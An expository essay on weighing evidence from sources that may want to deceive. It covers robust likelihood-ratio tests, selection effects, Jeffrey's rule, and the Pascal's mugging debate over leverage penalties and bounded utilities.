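Belief can recover without a separate check if the faulty test still carries a little information. Gunn and colleagues note that if a contaminated pot's results depend slightly on its origin, the probability of a British origin will fall towards one half as agreeing results accumulate, but eventually rise again towards certainty.

Suppose the test is positive for 90.5% of contaminated British pots and 89.5% of contaminated Italian ones. If every result is positive, the probability of a British origin peaks at 95.5% after five tests and falls to 59% after thirty. By then, the pot is almost certainly contaminated, so each further positive adds only about 0.05 dB in favour of Britain. The probability rises above 95% again after about 265 positives and reaches 99% after about 414.

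However, even a contaminated British pot should test negative about one time in ten, which counts against Britain. Each test of such a pot therefore provides only 0.0024 dB of evidence on average, so reaching 99% would take about 8,400 tests. An unbroken run of 414 positives would suggest another fault, such as an instrument stuck on "positive".

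## Evidence produced by someone who wants to be believed

A person who wants to be believed can find out what would convince the listener and then supply it, whereas an instrument stuck on "positive" gives the same reading whatever would convince its owner. If the woman who names random digits is a cheat and a listener offers to pay her after six correct answers, she will prepare six, or twelve if he asks for twelve.

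When the source wants to be believed, the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, depends on what she gains by being believed, what she can fake, and how much she knows about the listener's rule. It is therefore no longer a fixed property of the channel.

### What a fake costs and what it earns

A small model shows how these three things interact. Suppose a listener pays V once a display reaches a nominal strength of T decibels, and faking such a display costs c(T). If one fake can reach n listeners who all follow this rule, cheating is profitable when

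> c(T) < n × V

Let k be the probability that a false claimant fakes the display. This probability is fairly high when faking is profitable and much lower otherwise, though not zero, because some people cheat for fun or misjudge their costs. The remaining false claimants succeed only by luck. If a genuine claimant always succeeds, the earlier formula for a faulty channel gives the effective likelihood ratio, with the chance of failure s set to k and q set to 1.

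For example, let k be one in 100 when faking is profitable and one in a million when it isn't. Faking costs $1 at 0 dB, and the cost doubles with every 10 dB. Each listener pays $5.

| Nominal strength | Cost of faking | Effective strength, one victim ($5) | Effective strength, 10,000 victims ($50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | $4 | 17 dB | 17 dB |
| 30 dB | $8 | 30 dB | 20 dB |
| 60 dB | $64 | 57 dB | 20 dB |
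| 120 dB | $4,096 | 60 dB | 20 dB |
| 160 dB | $65,536 | 60 dB | 60 dB |

With one victim, faking stops being profitable at about 23 dB. With 10,000 victims, it stays profitable up to about 156 dB, so a 120 dB display provides only 20 dB of evidence. Cheating one listener out of $5 wouldn't justify so much trouble, but if 10,000 people are watching the same video, he has to consider what the cheat can collect from all of them. If she had to fake the display again for each victim, she would pay the cost each time, and the limit would go back to 23 dB.

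Some people would fake evidence even at a loss, so evidence that is unprofitable to fake can still provide at most 60 dB. That is far too little to overcome a prior of −100 dB.

The doubling cost is an assumption, and many tricks are cheaper. If a cheat can buy an earpiece and an accomplice for $300, he can give as many correct digits as anyone asks for. Cheating then costs $300 however strong the evidence is, so with more than 60 victims it is profitable no matter how many digits are required. Asking for stronger evidence helps only if that evidence is harder to fake. Betting against chance doesn't solve this either, because Ville's inequality limits the winnings only if the assumed probabilities are correct, and an earpiece makes them wrong.

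### Limiting what one observation can count for

Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, studied the case where a source can corrupt only some of the evidence. The usual test multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the observations, so a single very large or near-zero ratio can outweigh all the others. Huber proposed clipping (also called censoring) the ratios, which means replacing any ratio above an upper limit with that limit and any ratio below a lower limit with the lower limit.

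He assumed that each observation comes from the expected distribution with probability 1 − e, and from any other distribution with probability e. He then proved that the clipped test is minimax, meaning no other test has a smaller worst-case error. According to *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test* (2026), the proof holds for any finite number of observations.

The limits come from working out the most harmful contamination. If the claim is false, a faker does best to imitate the observations that a true claim would produce, in the same proportions. No feature of a very favourable observation then distinguishes a genuine one from a fake, so all such observations deserve the same likelihood ratio. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, give the equation for the upper limit, c:

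> (1 − e) × (P(L < c | claim false) + P(L ≥ c | claim true) ÷ c) = 1

Here L is the nominal likelihood ratio of one observation, and the probabilities are those without contamination. If the hypotheses are well separated, a false claim almost always gives a ratio below c and a true one almost always gives a ratio above it. Both probabilities are then close to 1, and the equation becomes

> (1 − e) × (1 + 1 ÷ c) = 1, so c = (1 − e) ÷ e

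With e at 0.01, the limit is 99 to 1, or 20 dB. It can't be higher, because neither probability can exceed 1. The same limit follows from how often each kind of claim produces a favourable observation. A true claim does so at least 99% of the time, because contamination can spoil at most 1%, and a false claim can do so 1% of the time.

| Share of observations that may be false (e) | Most that one observation can count for | Independent observations needed to overcome −100 dB |
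|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 to 1 (9.5 dB) | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 to 1 (20 dB) | 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 to 1 (40 dB) | 3 |

Independent observations still add up because a faker has to corrupt each one separately. If the chance of corrupting one is 1%, the chance of corrupting all six is 10^-12. Six observations, each worth 99 to 1, provide almost 120 dB of evidence.

Weak evidence loses little of its force. With e at 0.01, a head from the 60/40 coin counts for 1.46 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1, and a correct digit from the woman who claims never to miss counts for about 9.1 instead of 10. The lower limit matters more in her case. A wrong digit would normally refute her claim, but now it counts only 89 to 1 against her, because someone might have tampered with that digit. If e is too large, the test becomes useless. With the coin, this happens when e reaches one in six, because a true claim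 and a false one can then both produce heads half the time.

Huber's original test doesn't let you choose in advance the chance of accepting a false claim. Saha and Ramdas make this possible by dividing each clipped ratio by a number slightly above its largest possible average under a false claim. The product of these adjusted ratios then obeys Ville's inequality, even if the contaminator sees the earlier results before deciding how to corrupt the next one. By their formula, twelve correct digits are worth about 114 dB when e is 0.01, compared with 120 dB at face value.

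But the contaminator still has only a 1% chance of corrupting each digit. The woman's earpiece corrupts all twelve digits at once, so they should count as a single observation, worth at most 20 dB. Huber's model suits a collection of reports from many people, a few of whom may be lying, but not a display that one person controls from beginning to end.

Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021) report in their survey *Minimax Robust Detection* that the minimax approach is often criticized as too pessimistic. They think the criticism is sometimes justified, since a minimax test tolerates uncertainty instead of trying to reduce it. The objection is weaker when the source wants to deceive, because a faker will put errors where they do the most harm if he can, while random errors seldom fall there.

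When an improbable claim is true, clipping also weakens the genuine evidence for it, so an observation that favors the claim by a trillion to one counts for only 99 to one. Huber remarked that outliers may be the best source of information for improving a model. A reasoner who clips an extraordinary observation should therefore still investigate it.

### True facts chosen to persuade

A source can also mislead without faking anything. Suppose a man claims that he can make a fair coin land heads whenever he likes, and posts an unedited film of ten heads in a row. Chance produces this once in 1,024 attempts, so the film seems to provide 30 dB of evidence. But if he filmed 5,000 attempts at ten flips and posted the best one, he had a 99.2% chance of getting at least one such film without any special ability. The film then provides only about 0.03 dB. If he is equally likely to have filmed one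 attempt or 5,000, it provides 3 dB.

The remedy is to update on "he showed me this film" instead of "he threw ten heads". The Monty Hall problem is the standard example. One of three doors hides a car, and the other two hide goats. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. If the contestant picked door 1 and the host opens door 3, learning only that door 3 hides a goat would leave the other two doors equally likely to hide the car. But the host had to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2, and would have opened it only half the time if the car was behind door 1, so door 2 is twice as likely to hide the car.

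Selection becomes expensive much faster than trickery does. Getting T decibels by chance takes about 10^(T/10) attempts, so the cost rises tenfold with every 10 dB. At one cent per attempt, takings of $5 would pay for about 27 dB and takings of $50,000 for about 67 dB. The woman's twelve digits would take a trillion attempts and cost $10 billion. A listener can therefore rule out selection as an explanation of her performance, but not a $300 earpiece.

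A source's omissions are also evidence. Someone who could really control a coin could film fifty heads in a row as easily as ten. If such people would stop at ten only one time in ten, a film of ten heads from a man who made 5,000 attempts is evidence against his claim by a factor of about ten, because luck alone would almost certainly produce ten heads in that many attempts.

### Why a complete allowance for selection is out of reach

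Updating on "this was shown to me" requires a model of how the source decides what to show. Abram Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that no bounded reasoner can do this completely, even with a source that never lies and whose next statement is easy to predict. He gives four conditions that he says a listener can't meet together:

- The listener gives some probability to the speaker reciting any list of statements that a program could generate.
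- The listener believes that whatever the speaker says is true.
- The listener's probabilities for a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- A program can calculate all the listener's probabilities.

Suppose the speaker recites theorems of arithmetic, and the listener gives some probability to the hypothesis that the speaker will eventually recite every theorem that follows from the standard axioms. After enough theorems, this probability rises above one half. The listener must then think each theorem more likely than not to be recited and, since the speaker is honest, more likely true than false. The negation of each theorem therefore gets a probability below one half. A program that calculated the listener's probabilities could separate all the theorems from all the statements that the axioms refute, and logicians have proved that no program can do that.

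Demski calls this a "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and gives only a sketch of a proof. One objection is that no real source is perfectly honest. He replies that the listener only has to consider perfect honesty possible, because the probabilities that assume it would then be impossible to calculate. Commenters also objected that the difficulty comes from reasoning about everything an endless process will ever produce, and has little to do with filtered evidence. Demski partly accepted this and said the result, as research, would be better presented as a result about beliefs in mathematical statements.

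The commenters' objection seems right. The argument needs an endless list of statements, while a listener judging the film of ten heads can list a few ways the man might have chosen it. One commenter suggested assuming honesty only over a limited period, which may be possible to calculate. Demski himself says the usual Bayesian treatment still seems compelling in practice, and that he has no convincing everyday case where it fails. A more common problem is that the listener has no idea how the source chooses what to reveal. A general whose enemy sends him true information about its troops can list possible motives, but may have no basis for assigning them probabilities.

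### Messages and Jeffrey's rule

Bayes' rule, as usually stated, assumes that the reasoner is certain of the evidence after observing it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey denied that people have any such certainty. Someone who sees a cloth by candlelight may become 70% sure that it is green without being able to state any fact that they have learned for certain. His rule for such cases, now called Jeffrey's rule, is

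> new P(H) = P(H | E) × q + P(H | not E) × (1 − q)

where H is the claim, E is the uncertain evidence, and q is the probability of E after the experience. If q is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating.

Suppose a listener hears the woman's first digit over a bad telephone line and becomes 80% sure that it was correct. His prior for her claim was 10^-10. A correct digit would raise it to about 10^-9, and a wrong one would reduce it to zero. Jeffrey's rule gives 0.8 × 10^-9, which is 8 times the prior, or an increase of 9 dB.

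Defenders of the ordinary rule reply that the listener is at least certain of the sound he heard. Before hearing it, he put the odds of a correct digit at 1 to 9, and now he puts them at 4 to 1, so the sound must be 36 times as likely after a correct digit as after a wrong one. If her claim is true, the digit is always correct, so the sound's relative probability is 36. If she is guessing, it is 0.1 × 36 + 0.9 × 1, or 4.5. The likelihood ratio is 36 ÷ 4.5, which is again 8.

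The two methods agree here because the listener could work backwards from his new belief to the probability of the sound. Jeffrey's supporters object that this is Bayes' rule in name only, since the listener decided how far to change his mind and then invented an observation to match. They also deny that a noisy signal becomes a certain observation at any definite point, because each stage from the eye to the brain can introduce errors. In Demski's dialogue between an orthodox Bayesian and a critic, the Bayesian answers that there is such a point, for example when nerve signals reach the brain or a camera outputs pixel values. The critic replies that people also change their minds by reasoning, which brings in no new signal.

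When evidence comes from a possible cheat, updating on the message is safer than using Jeffrey's rule. Jeffrey's rule takes q from the listener's reaction, which a good performer knows how to influence. The rule also assumes that the experience affects the claim only by changing the probability of E. Hearing twelve correct digits may make a listener certain that they were correct, but they would be correct whether the performer has the ability or an earpiece. The listener still has to account for the earpiece when he works out P(H | E), and Jeffrey's rule doesn't include that step. The rule is most useful for blurred or noisy evidence, when the listener can judge the effect of an experience but can't describe the experience itself.

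### Becoming certain of something false

Even endless evidence does not always correct a mistake. Joseph Doob proved in 1953 that a reasoner whose probabilities are countably additive must give probability 1 to eventually becoming certain of the truth about any hypothesis that an endless series of observations would settle. But probability 1 still allows exceptions, and *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) examines them. The paper calls a series of observations deceptive if the observations lead the reasoner to certainty in a falsehood, even though no deceiver is involved.

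Their first result concerns a hypothesis that has a prior of 1 but could still be false. If the reasoner considers every finite run of data possible, they will remain certain of the hypothesis on every endless series that makes it false. For example, many standard priors for coin flips give probability 1 to the share of heads settling to a fixed value. A reasoner with such a prior will remain certain that the share will settle, even if it keeps swinging up and down forever. This is another case of Cromwell's rule, applied to an assumption that many statisticians make without thinking.

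The second result concerns priors that some philosophers proposed as more modest, because they give a positive probability to failing to find the truth. These priors are not countably additive. Suppose a reasoner gives a probability of 1% to the share of heads swinging forever between values near 0 and values near 1. In the construction that Gong and colleagues examine, this probability stays above 0 only while the flips match one particular sequence. After the first mismatch, the reasoner is permanently certain that the share will not swing in this way. If it does, the reasoner is certain of a falsehood, despite giving this outcome a 1% chance at the start.

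Gong and colleagues conclude that such priors are not modest, because the initial 1% has no effect on what the reasoner later believes or does. To the reasoner, false certainty feels the same as true certainty.

They also cite earlier work showing that an experimenter can design a test that is sure to mislead a reasoner whose probabilities are not countably additive. This can't happen to a countably additive reasoner who knows how the test works. Its prior is the average of its possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, so any test that could raise its belief could also lower it.

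But this protection depends on the reasoner's own probabilities. A listener who assigns a prior of zero to tricks expects every false claim to fail sooner or later, so he will become almost certain of the woman's ability as she keeps naming the digits she hears through her earpiece.

### Checks, random questions and secret thresholds

The best protection against selected evidence is a check that the source didn't choose. If the man with the coin throws ten heads at a time the listener picks, his 5,000 earlier attempts no longer matter, and the new throws provide close to 30 dB of evidence if there is no trick. Huber's result also implies that several checks provide more evidence than one long one, as long as a cheat would have to corrupt each of them separately.

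Random questions make cheating harder, because the source must prepare for everything the listener might ask. Suppose a medium claims to be in contact with a listener's dead grandfather and has secretly researched half the facts about his life. If she chooses the topics, she will never be wrong. If the listener draws 20 questions at random from a long list, the chance that she has researched all the answers is about one in a million, so a perfect score provides up to 60 dB of evidence. If she has researched 90% of the facts, a perfect score provides only 9 dB. The listener must keep each question secret until he asks it, but hearing the earlier questions doesn't help her predict the next one. Similarly, the learners that Managoli and Prabhakaran designed move partly at random, and their error guarantee holds even if the opponent has seen every past state.

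A test must randomize something the trick can't work around. The woman's digits are already random, but her accomplice can look them up as easily as anyone else. It would be better to choose the room, the machine and the staff at random, because she would have to corrupt every one that might be chosen.

A secret threshold makes it harder for a cheat to know how much evidence to fake. In the cost model, a cheat facing a publicly known threshold of 120 dB can spend $4,096 and collect $50,000. Now suppose each of the 10,000 listeners secretly demands 160 dB with 92% probability and accepts 120 dB otherwise. A fake of 120 dB would bring in only $4,000 on average, which is less than it costs. A fake of 160 dB would convince everyone but cost $65,536, which is more than the $50,000 it would bring in. Someone with a real ability could reach 160 dB with little extra effort.

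This works only if the cheat has to decide in advance how much to fake. If she can keep adding digits until people pay, she doesn't need to know their thresholds. It also fails if faking stronger evidence is no harder for her, as with the earpiece, because she can then fake more than anyone would demand.

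## Pascal's mugger and priors that no evidence can overcome

Pascal's mugger relies on the size of the stakes he claims and offers no evidence, not even the false evidence that a cheat who names random digits has to produce. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced him in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) as a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below it, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

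The stranger is almost certainly lying. But someone who wants to save as many lives as possible on average will multiply the number of lives by the probability that the stranger is telling the truth. Yudkowsky points out that even if this probability were a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1, the product would still be practically 3^^^^3. Someone who followed this calculation would pay the stranger, which hardly anyone thinks is right.

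The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story in 2009 as a dialogue in which Blaise Pascal is the victim. The mugger has forgotten his weapon, so he offers to repay Pascal later with something far more valuable, and Pascal gives up his wallet for a promised 10^18 days of happy life. As *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* explains, this mugger first asks his victim for a probability and then names a reward large enough to outweigh it. If the victim says one in a quadrillion, the promise of 10^18 days has an expected value of 1,000 days.

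Yudkowsky replies in *Pascal's Muggle* that a number like 10^18 doesn't raise the difficulty he had in mind, because he would happily give a probability below 10^-18 to a random person's having such powers. Bostrom's Pascal went wrong by stating one probability for any promise the mugger might make. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that the possible promises can't all have at least some fixed positive probability, because there are infinitely many of them and their probabilities would add up to infinity. Larger promises must therefore become less probable in the long run, but their probabilities may not fall fast enough to keep the expected number of lives finite. If the probability of a promise of 10^k lives fell in proportion to 1/k², for example, the probabilities would have a finite sum, but the expected number of lives would still grow without limit.

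### Payoffs that outgrow the complexity penalty

The complexity penalty, which halves a prior for each further bit of description, looks severe enough to stop the mugger. To test it, Yudkowsky has him promise to save a googolplex lives, a much smaller number than 3^^^^3. Suppose that the mugger's powers and motives take 1,000 bits to describe and the number takes another 100. The prior is then 2^-1100, or about 10^-331, and the expected number of lives saved is

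> 10^(10^100) × 10^-331 = 10^(10^100 − 331)

The penalty removes 331 zeros from a number that has 10^100 of them. To cancel the payoff, the description would have to be about 3.3 × 10^100 bits long, far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

If the mugger had to write out his number in full, the penalty would offset the size of the payoff, because a number with L binary digits is always less than 2^L. But if those digits specify a power of ten, they can describe a number as large as 10^(2^L − 1). For example, twenty bits lower the prior by a factor of about a million but can describe a payoff with about a million zeros.

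Some readers answer that the mugger is just as likely to do the opposite of what he says, so the two possibilities cancel. A similar answer works against Pascal's original wager on an infinite reward in heaven, since rival gods could offer infinite rewards for the opposite behaviour. The mugger's stakes are finite, however, so the possibilities cancel only if their probabilities match almost exactly. Suppose that saving and killing a googolplex people each start at a probability of 10^-331, and that the mugger's promise makes saving them 1% more probable. The difference is 10^-333, but multiplying it by a googolplex still gives a number with about 10^100 zeros. One commenter on the 2007 essay argues that some such difference is to be expected because people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

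### Sums that never settle

Refusing to listen to muggers wouldn't solve the problem, because a reasoner can think of such possibilities unprompted. Suppose the nth hypothesis on a list has a prior of 2^-n and puts 10^n lives at stake, so that it contributes 5^n expected lives. The first ten hypotheses together contribute about 12 million and the eleventh alone contributes about 49 million, so the total grows without limit. If paying would save lives under some hypotheses and cause deaths under others, the running total swings between ever larger gains and losses, and whether it favors paying always depends on the last hypothesis considered.

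If the nth hypothesis has a prior probability of at most 2^-n, it adds at most 2^-n to the predicted probability of an observation, because it can't give that observation a probability above 1. Later hypotheses therefore soon have a negligible effect on the prediction. They can still have a large effect on expected utility, which is the average of how good the outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities, unless there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be.

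In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), Peter de Blanc proved that expected utilities converge if and only if the utilities are bounded, meaning that they all lie within finite limits. The proof assumes that a program can calculate the utility of every outcome and that the priors come from a complexity penalty.

A simplified argument shows why. If utilities have no upper limit, a short program can search through outcomes until it finds one worth more than 10^n. Specifying n takes at most about 2 × log2(n) bits, including a marker for where the number ends, so the program's prior is at least some fixed constant divided by n². It therefore adds at least that constant times 10^n ÷ n² to the expected utility, and this amount grows without limit as n increases.

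*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that interacts with an unknown environment and whose utility depends only on what it perceives. If its utilities are computable and unbounded, the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between any two policies. De Blanc suggests several ways to avoid this, including a narrower set of hypotheses and utilities that depend on more than perceptions, but thinks that bounding the utilities may be the simplest.

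### The leverage penalty

Another approach is to lower the priors of hypotheses that involve enormous numbers. In the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky considered penalizing a hypothesis for the memory and running time needed to simulate it. He called this a hack and doubted that it was true, because it would also favour the theory that galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop. *Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* argues that a world of n people should have a complexity proportional to n, because simulating it takes that much memory. But the complexity penalty depends on a program's length, and a short program can use any amount of memory.

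The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason for a low prior in a comment on the 2007 essay. If the fate of a googolplex people depends on one person's five dollars, almost everyone involved depends on someone else's decision. The mugger's story is unlikely because it requires his victim to be one of the few who decide.

Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty and makes the argument numerical. Suppose that at most ten events determine a person's fate, and that at most ten people are responsible for each event. In a population of M, there can then be at most 100 × M pairs of a person who decides and a person whose fate they decide. Someone who decides the fate of N people belongs to N of these pairs, so there can be at most 100 × M ÷ N such deciders. The chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them is at most

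> 100 ÷ N

Multiplying this by N gives at most 100 expected lives, however large N is. Yudkowsky usually drops the 100 and uses a prior of 1/N, which gives one expected life.

One expected life for five dollars is still an excellent bargain, so the leverage penalty can't replace the complexity penalty. It also doesn't make the sum of expected lives converge. If the mugger might save N people with probability 1/N, or N + 1 people with probability 1/(N + 1), and so on, each possibility adds one expected life and the total is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore multiplies the two penalties. A hypothesis about saving N people that takes L bits to describe then has a prior of 2^-L ÷ N and contributes 2^-L expected lives. For the mugger with the 1,100-bit description, that is about 10^-331 of a life.

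*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives a different reason for a penalty exactly proportional to N. If the penalty grew more slowly, the mugger could always win by promising more. If it grew faster, he could gain by splitting the promise into parts. With a prior of 1/N², for example, 2,000 separate promises of N/2,000 lives would be worth four million times as much in total as one promise of N lives. A faster penalty therefore values the same total differently depending on how the mugger divides it, but this is not a strong objection, since small promises are often more credible than large ones.

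Hanson's reasoning also assumes a finite population. In an infinite universe, everybody could decide the fate of N others, so counting pairs would not limit how common such power is. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and suggests that infinity may be the problem.

### The sky splits open

*Pascal's Muggle* gets its name from a victim who applies the leverage penalty consistently. In the Harry Potter books, a Muggle is a person without magic. The victim refuses to pay because he thinks the probability that he can do so much good is about one in a googolplex. The mugger's clothes then turn into black robes full of tiny galaxies, and a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky. People in the next street scream, apparently because they see it too. The gap shows an image of the mugger at a keyboard with a green button, which he says will save the googolplex lives.

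The victim still refuses. He now accepts that the mugger may control the simulation they live in, but he denies that the button will save a googolplex people. The mugger offers to rearrange the planets and let observatories confirm it. The victim replies that this wouldn't be enough either, and the mugger disappears with his button.

A few days later, a colleague at the victim's physics institute finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. But the equations imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. Those people will exist only if humanity survives, so people alive now would have enormous leverage over them. The victim concludes that the equations must be wrong. This objection is more serious than the scene in the alley, because the leverage penalty seems to override ordinary scientific evidence.

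The victim would do better, though, to accept the equations and doubt that he is one of the few early humans on whom everything depends. Hanson's argument makes that part of the story improbable. In a universe with a googolplex people, a huge number would have exactly his experiences by chance, through hallucinations or random arrangements of matter. If each person had even one chance in 10^(10^26) of this, about 10^(10^100 − 10^26) people would share his experiences without being in his position.

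### The most that a lifetime of evidence could prove

Yudkowsky's assumptions allow us to calculate how much evidence a person could ever receive. Suppose someone takes in a million bits a second for a hundred years, or about 3.2 × 10^15 bits. Each bit has at least one chance in a trillion of being wrong. A false claim could therefore produce any given bit with a probability of at least 10^-12, while a true claim could produce it with a probability of at most 1. One bit can provide a likelihood ratio of at most 10^12. If the errors are independent, the limit for the whole century is

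> (10^12)^(3.2 × 10^15) ≈ 10^(4 × 10^16)

Yudkowsky's limit of 10^(10^26) is far looser, but both limits are tiny compared with a googolplex. Overcoming prior odds of one in a googolplex would take more than 10^83 centuries of evidence, with every bit as favourable as possible.

The real limit is far lower, because a single fault can corrupt all the bits at once. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a convincing hallucination on a given day, and one such hallucination in 100 million is of a man opening the sky and promising to save lives. The scene then has a probability of at least 10^-12 even if the mugger has no powers. By the formula for a faulty evidence channel, the scene's effective likelihood ratio can't exceed 10^12, or 120 dB. The screams from the next street add little, since the victim may be hallucinating them too.

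*Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* objects that evidence can overcome any prior if it is improbable enough. Its example is a machine that picks a random integer up to 3^^^^3 and displays 7. This result had a prior probability of about 1/3^^^^3, yet anyone who saw it would surely believe it. A commenter replies that the observer should conclude that the machine, or their own senses or memory, had failed.

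The commenter is right, as the notebook of coin flips from the first section shows. The notebook could make a sequence with a prior of one in a million believable because mistakes would spread over a million wrong sequences. Mistakes would not spread evenly over the integers up to 3^^^^3, because nearly all of those integers have too many digits for anybody to read, while a faulty display could easily show a 7.

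Given these limits, a prior that a lifetime of perfect evidence could overcome must be at least about 10^-(4 × 10^16). Multiplying even the lowest such prior by a googolplex lives gives more than 10^(10^99) expected lives, so a reasoner who values every life equally would pay the mugger before seeing any evidence. A prior low enough to prevent this is too low for even a lifetime of perfect evidence to overcome.

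### Being an early human

At smaller scales, a leverage penalty can be severe without being permanent. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that humanity's descendants will spread to other galaxies and live a total of 10^80 centuries. About 10^11 humans have lived so far, for a century or less each, and the whole of that future may depend on them. Allowing for ten such decisive groups, the leverage penalty gives a prior of about

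> 10 × 10^11 ÷ 10^80 = 10^-68

for being in this position. That is −680 dB, which 226 bits of evidence would bring to even odds.

Yudkowsky thinks people get this evidence by looking around the room. If only early humans have experiences like theirs, these experiences occur in 10^11 of 10^80 centuries of life and provide a likelihood ratio of about 10^69. Being one of, say, 10,000 people who make a major contribution to humanity's survival lowers the probability by only another factor of 10^7, or about 23 bits.

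The same reasoning answers an objection in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*. If humanity's chance of affecting N people starts at 1/N, then its chance of doing anything about global warming would seem to be one in hundreds of billions or less, since so many people will live in the future. But that is only a prior, and even if it is one in 100 billion, about 37 bits of evidence would bring it to even odds. Climate science can easily provide more than that.

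However, the figure of 226 bits depends on people's experiences being what they seem. If one future century in 10^60 were a realistic re-enactment of early human life, there would be 10^20 re-enactments and only 10^11 originals. Someone with an early human's experiences would then have about one chance in a billion of being an original. Yudkowsky accepts that simulations could reduce people's leverage this way, but says the leverage penalty itself gives no reason to believe in them. He is right, so evidence of being an early human has to be judged like any other evidence that might be false.

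### Paying in proportion to the evidence

The leverage penalty has another odd result. A victim who gives the mugger a prior of 1/N sees the sky split open, and judges that this is a billion times more probable if the mugger is telling the truth. He raises the probability to 10^9/N, which is still practically zero. But if it is true, paying will save N people, so the expected number of lives is

> N × 10^9 ÷ N = 10^9

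He pays, though he is still almost certain that he is wasting his five dollars. The result would be the same if the mugger had promised a larger number, because N cancels and only the strength of the evidence matters.

Yudkowsky finds this more sensible than ignoring the sky, but suspicious, because it makes the victim act on a possibility that he gives a probability of about 10^9/N, however large N is. Yudkowsky would rather reconsider the prior itself after seeing something it had practically ruled out.

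His calculation also leaves out the complexity penalty he later recommends, and including it can reverse the decision. The table gives the expected number of lives for any N, depending on how many bits it takes to describe the mugger's story.

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Leverage penalty only | With 20 bits of complexity | With 332 bits of complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 1 | 10^-6 | 10^-100 |
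| 10^9 | 10^9 | 1,000 | 10^-91 |
| 10^12 | 10^12 | 10^6 | 10^-88 |

Yudkowsky guessed that the mugger's story would take more than 332 bits to describe. If so, a victim with both penalties would keep his money even after the sky opened. If hallucination limits the evidence to a factor of 10^12, nothing the mugger could show him would change his mind. With a 20-bit story, the same victim should refuse at first and pay after the display. The behaviour Yudkowsky describes therefore depends on the story's description length, which nobody knows how to measure.

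### Does anyone really have such a prior?

Alex Mennen, in *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, continues his criticism of the leverage penalty from an earlier essay. He doubts that people refuse the mugger because they give his claim a probability of 1/N. Suppose the mugger splits the sky, then adds that if he is telling the truth about the N lives, a particular outsider will win tomorrow's horse race. Mennen thinks most people would then consider betting on the horse at good odds. Someone who gave the claim a probability of 10^12/N would ignore the tip, because it depends on the claim being true and they are certain it is false.

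The example is persuasive but not conclusive. A person might back the horse because a man who can open the sky may well know about races, whether or not he can save N people. The bet would test the prior only if the bettor believed that the tip was worthless unless the exact claim about N was true, and it is hard to know how anyone would feel about such a bet.

Mennen also argues that the penalty fails for a reasoner who chooses one policy for all copies of himself. Suppose there are N copies of the victim, and an honest mugger approaches exactly one and will kill the others if that copy refuses to pay. All the copies follow the same policy, so it determines what happens to N people. This is true whichever copy the victim is, so the 1/N penalty for being the one approached doesn't apply.

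Critics reply that there might instead be N copies and no honest muggers, with one copy in ten billion meeting an ordinary liar. A policy of paying would then waste five dollars N ÷ 10^10 times. Since this hypothesis is far more probable and its cost also grows with N, it can outweigh the first. Mennen answers with a world of N² copies in which N of them meet honest muggers, each with N lives at stake. The critics can answer with N² copies and no honest muggers, he can move to N³, and so on. He compares this to the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which seems to equal 0 or 1 depending on how the terms are grouped, but never converges.

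He concludes that Hanson's argument gives no reason to expect a finite population, so it can't guarantee finite expected utilities. He had earlier argued that someone who values all lives equally should pay, but came to think that such a person has no coherent preference either way. His criticism of Hanson's argument is a strong objection to the leverage penalty by itself. Yudkowsky's combined penalty avoids it by dividing a fixed total weight among universes according to their complexity, then dividing each universe's share among its inhabitants, so that each one counts for less the more there are. Mennen agrees that expected utilities would then converge, but sees no strong reason to believe that reality has such weights. Without them, he can't see why it should matter so much whether an experience takes place in one part of the universe or another.

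Doubt about the penalty also restores the mugger's argument. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* points out that nobody can be certain of an argument for a prior of 1/N. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the argument is wrong and the right prior is the 10^-331 from the complexity penalty alone. The victim's overall prior is then at least 10^-337, and the expected number of lives is again enormous. The essay's author replies that allowing for such errors in every possible claim would make the probabilities add up to more than 1. Here they wouldn't, because the priors from the complexity penalty already add up to no more than 1, and a weighted average of two such sets of priors can't add up to more than 1 either.

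### Refusing because of who else would ask

Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the mugger's claim is far more probable than one in a googolplex, but he would still refuse to pay at first, because people who pay for unsupported promises attract liars. Robbers carry guns because victims give money to people with guns, and they would carry bananas if that worked too. He would pay once the sky had split open. Anyone able to split the sky could get five dollars more easily in other ways, so paying him wouldn't encourage ordinary cheats.

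This explains the behaviour most people find natural, and it agrees with the earlier result that evidence is more convincing when faking it would cost more than it earns. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an essay from October 2025, similarly says that anyone could extract money from a person who gives in to the mugger.

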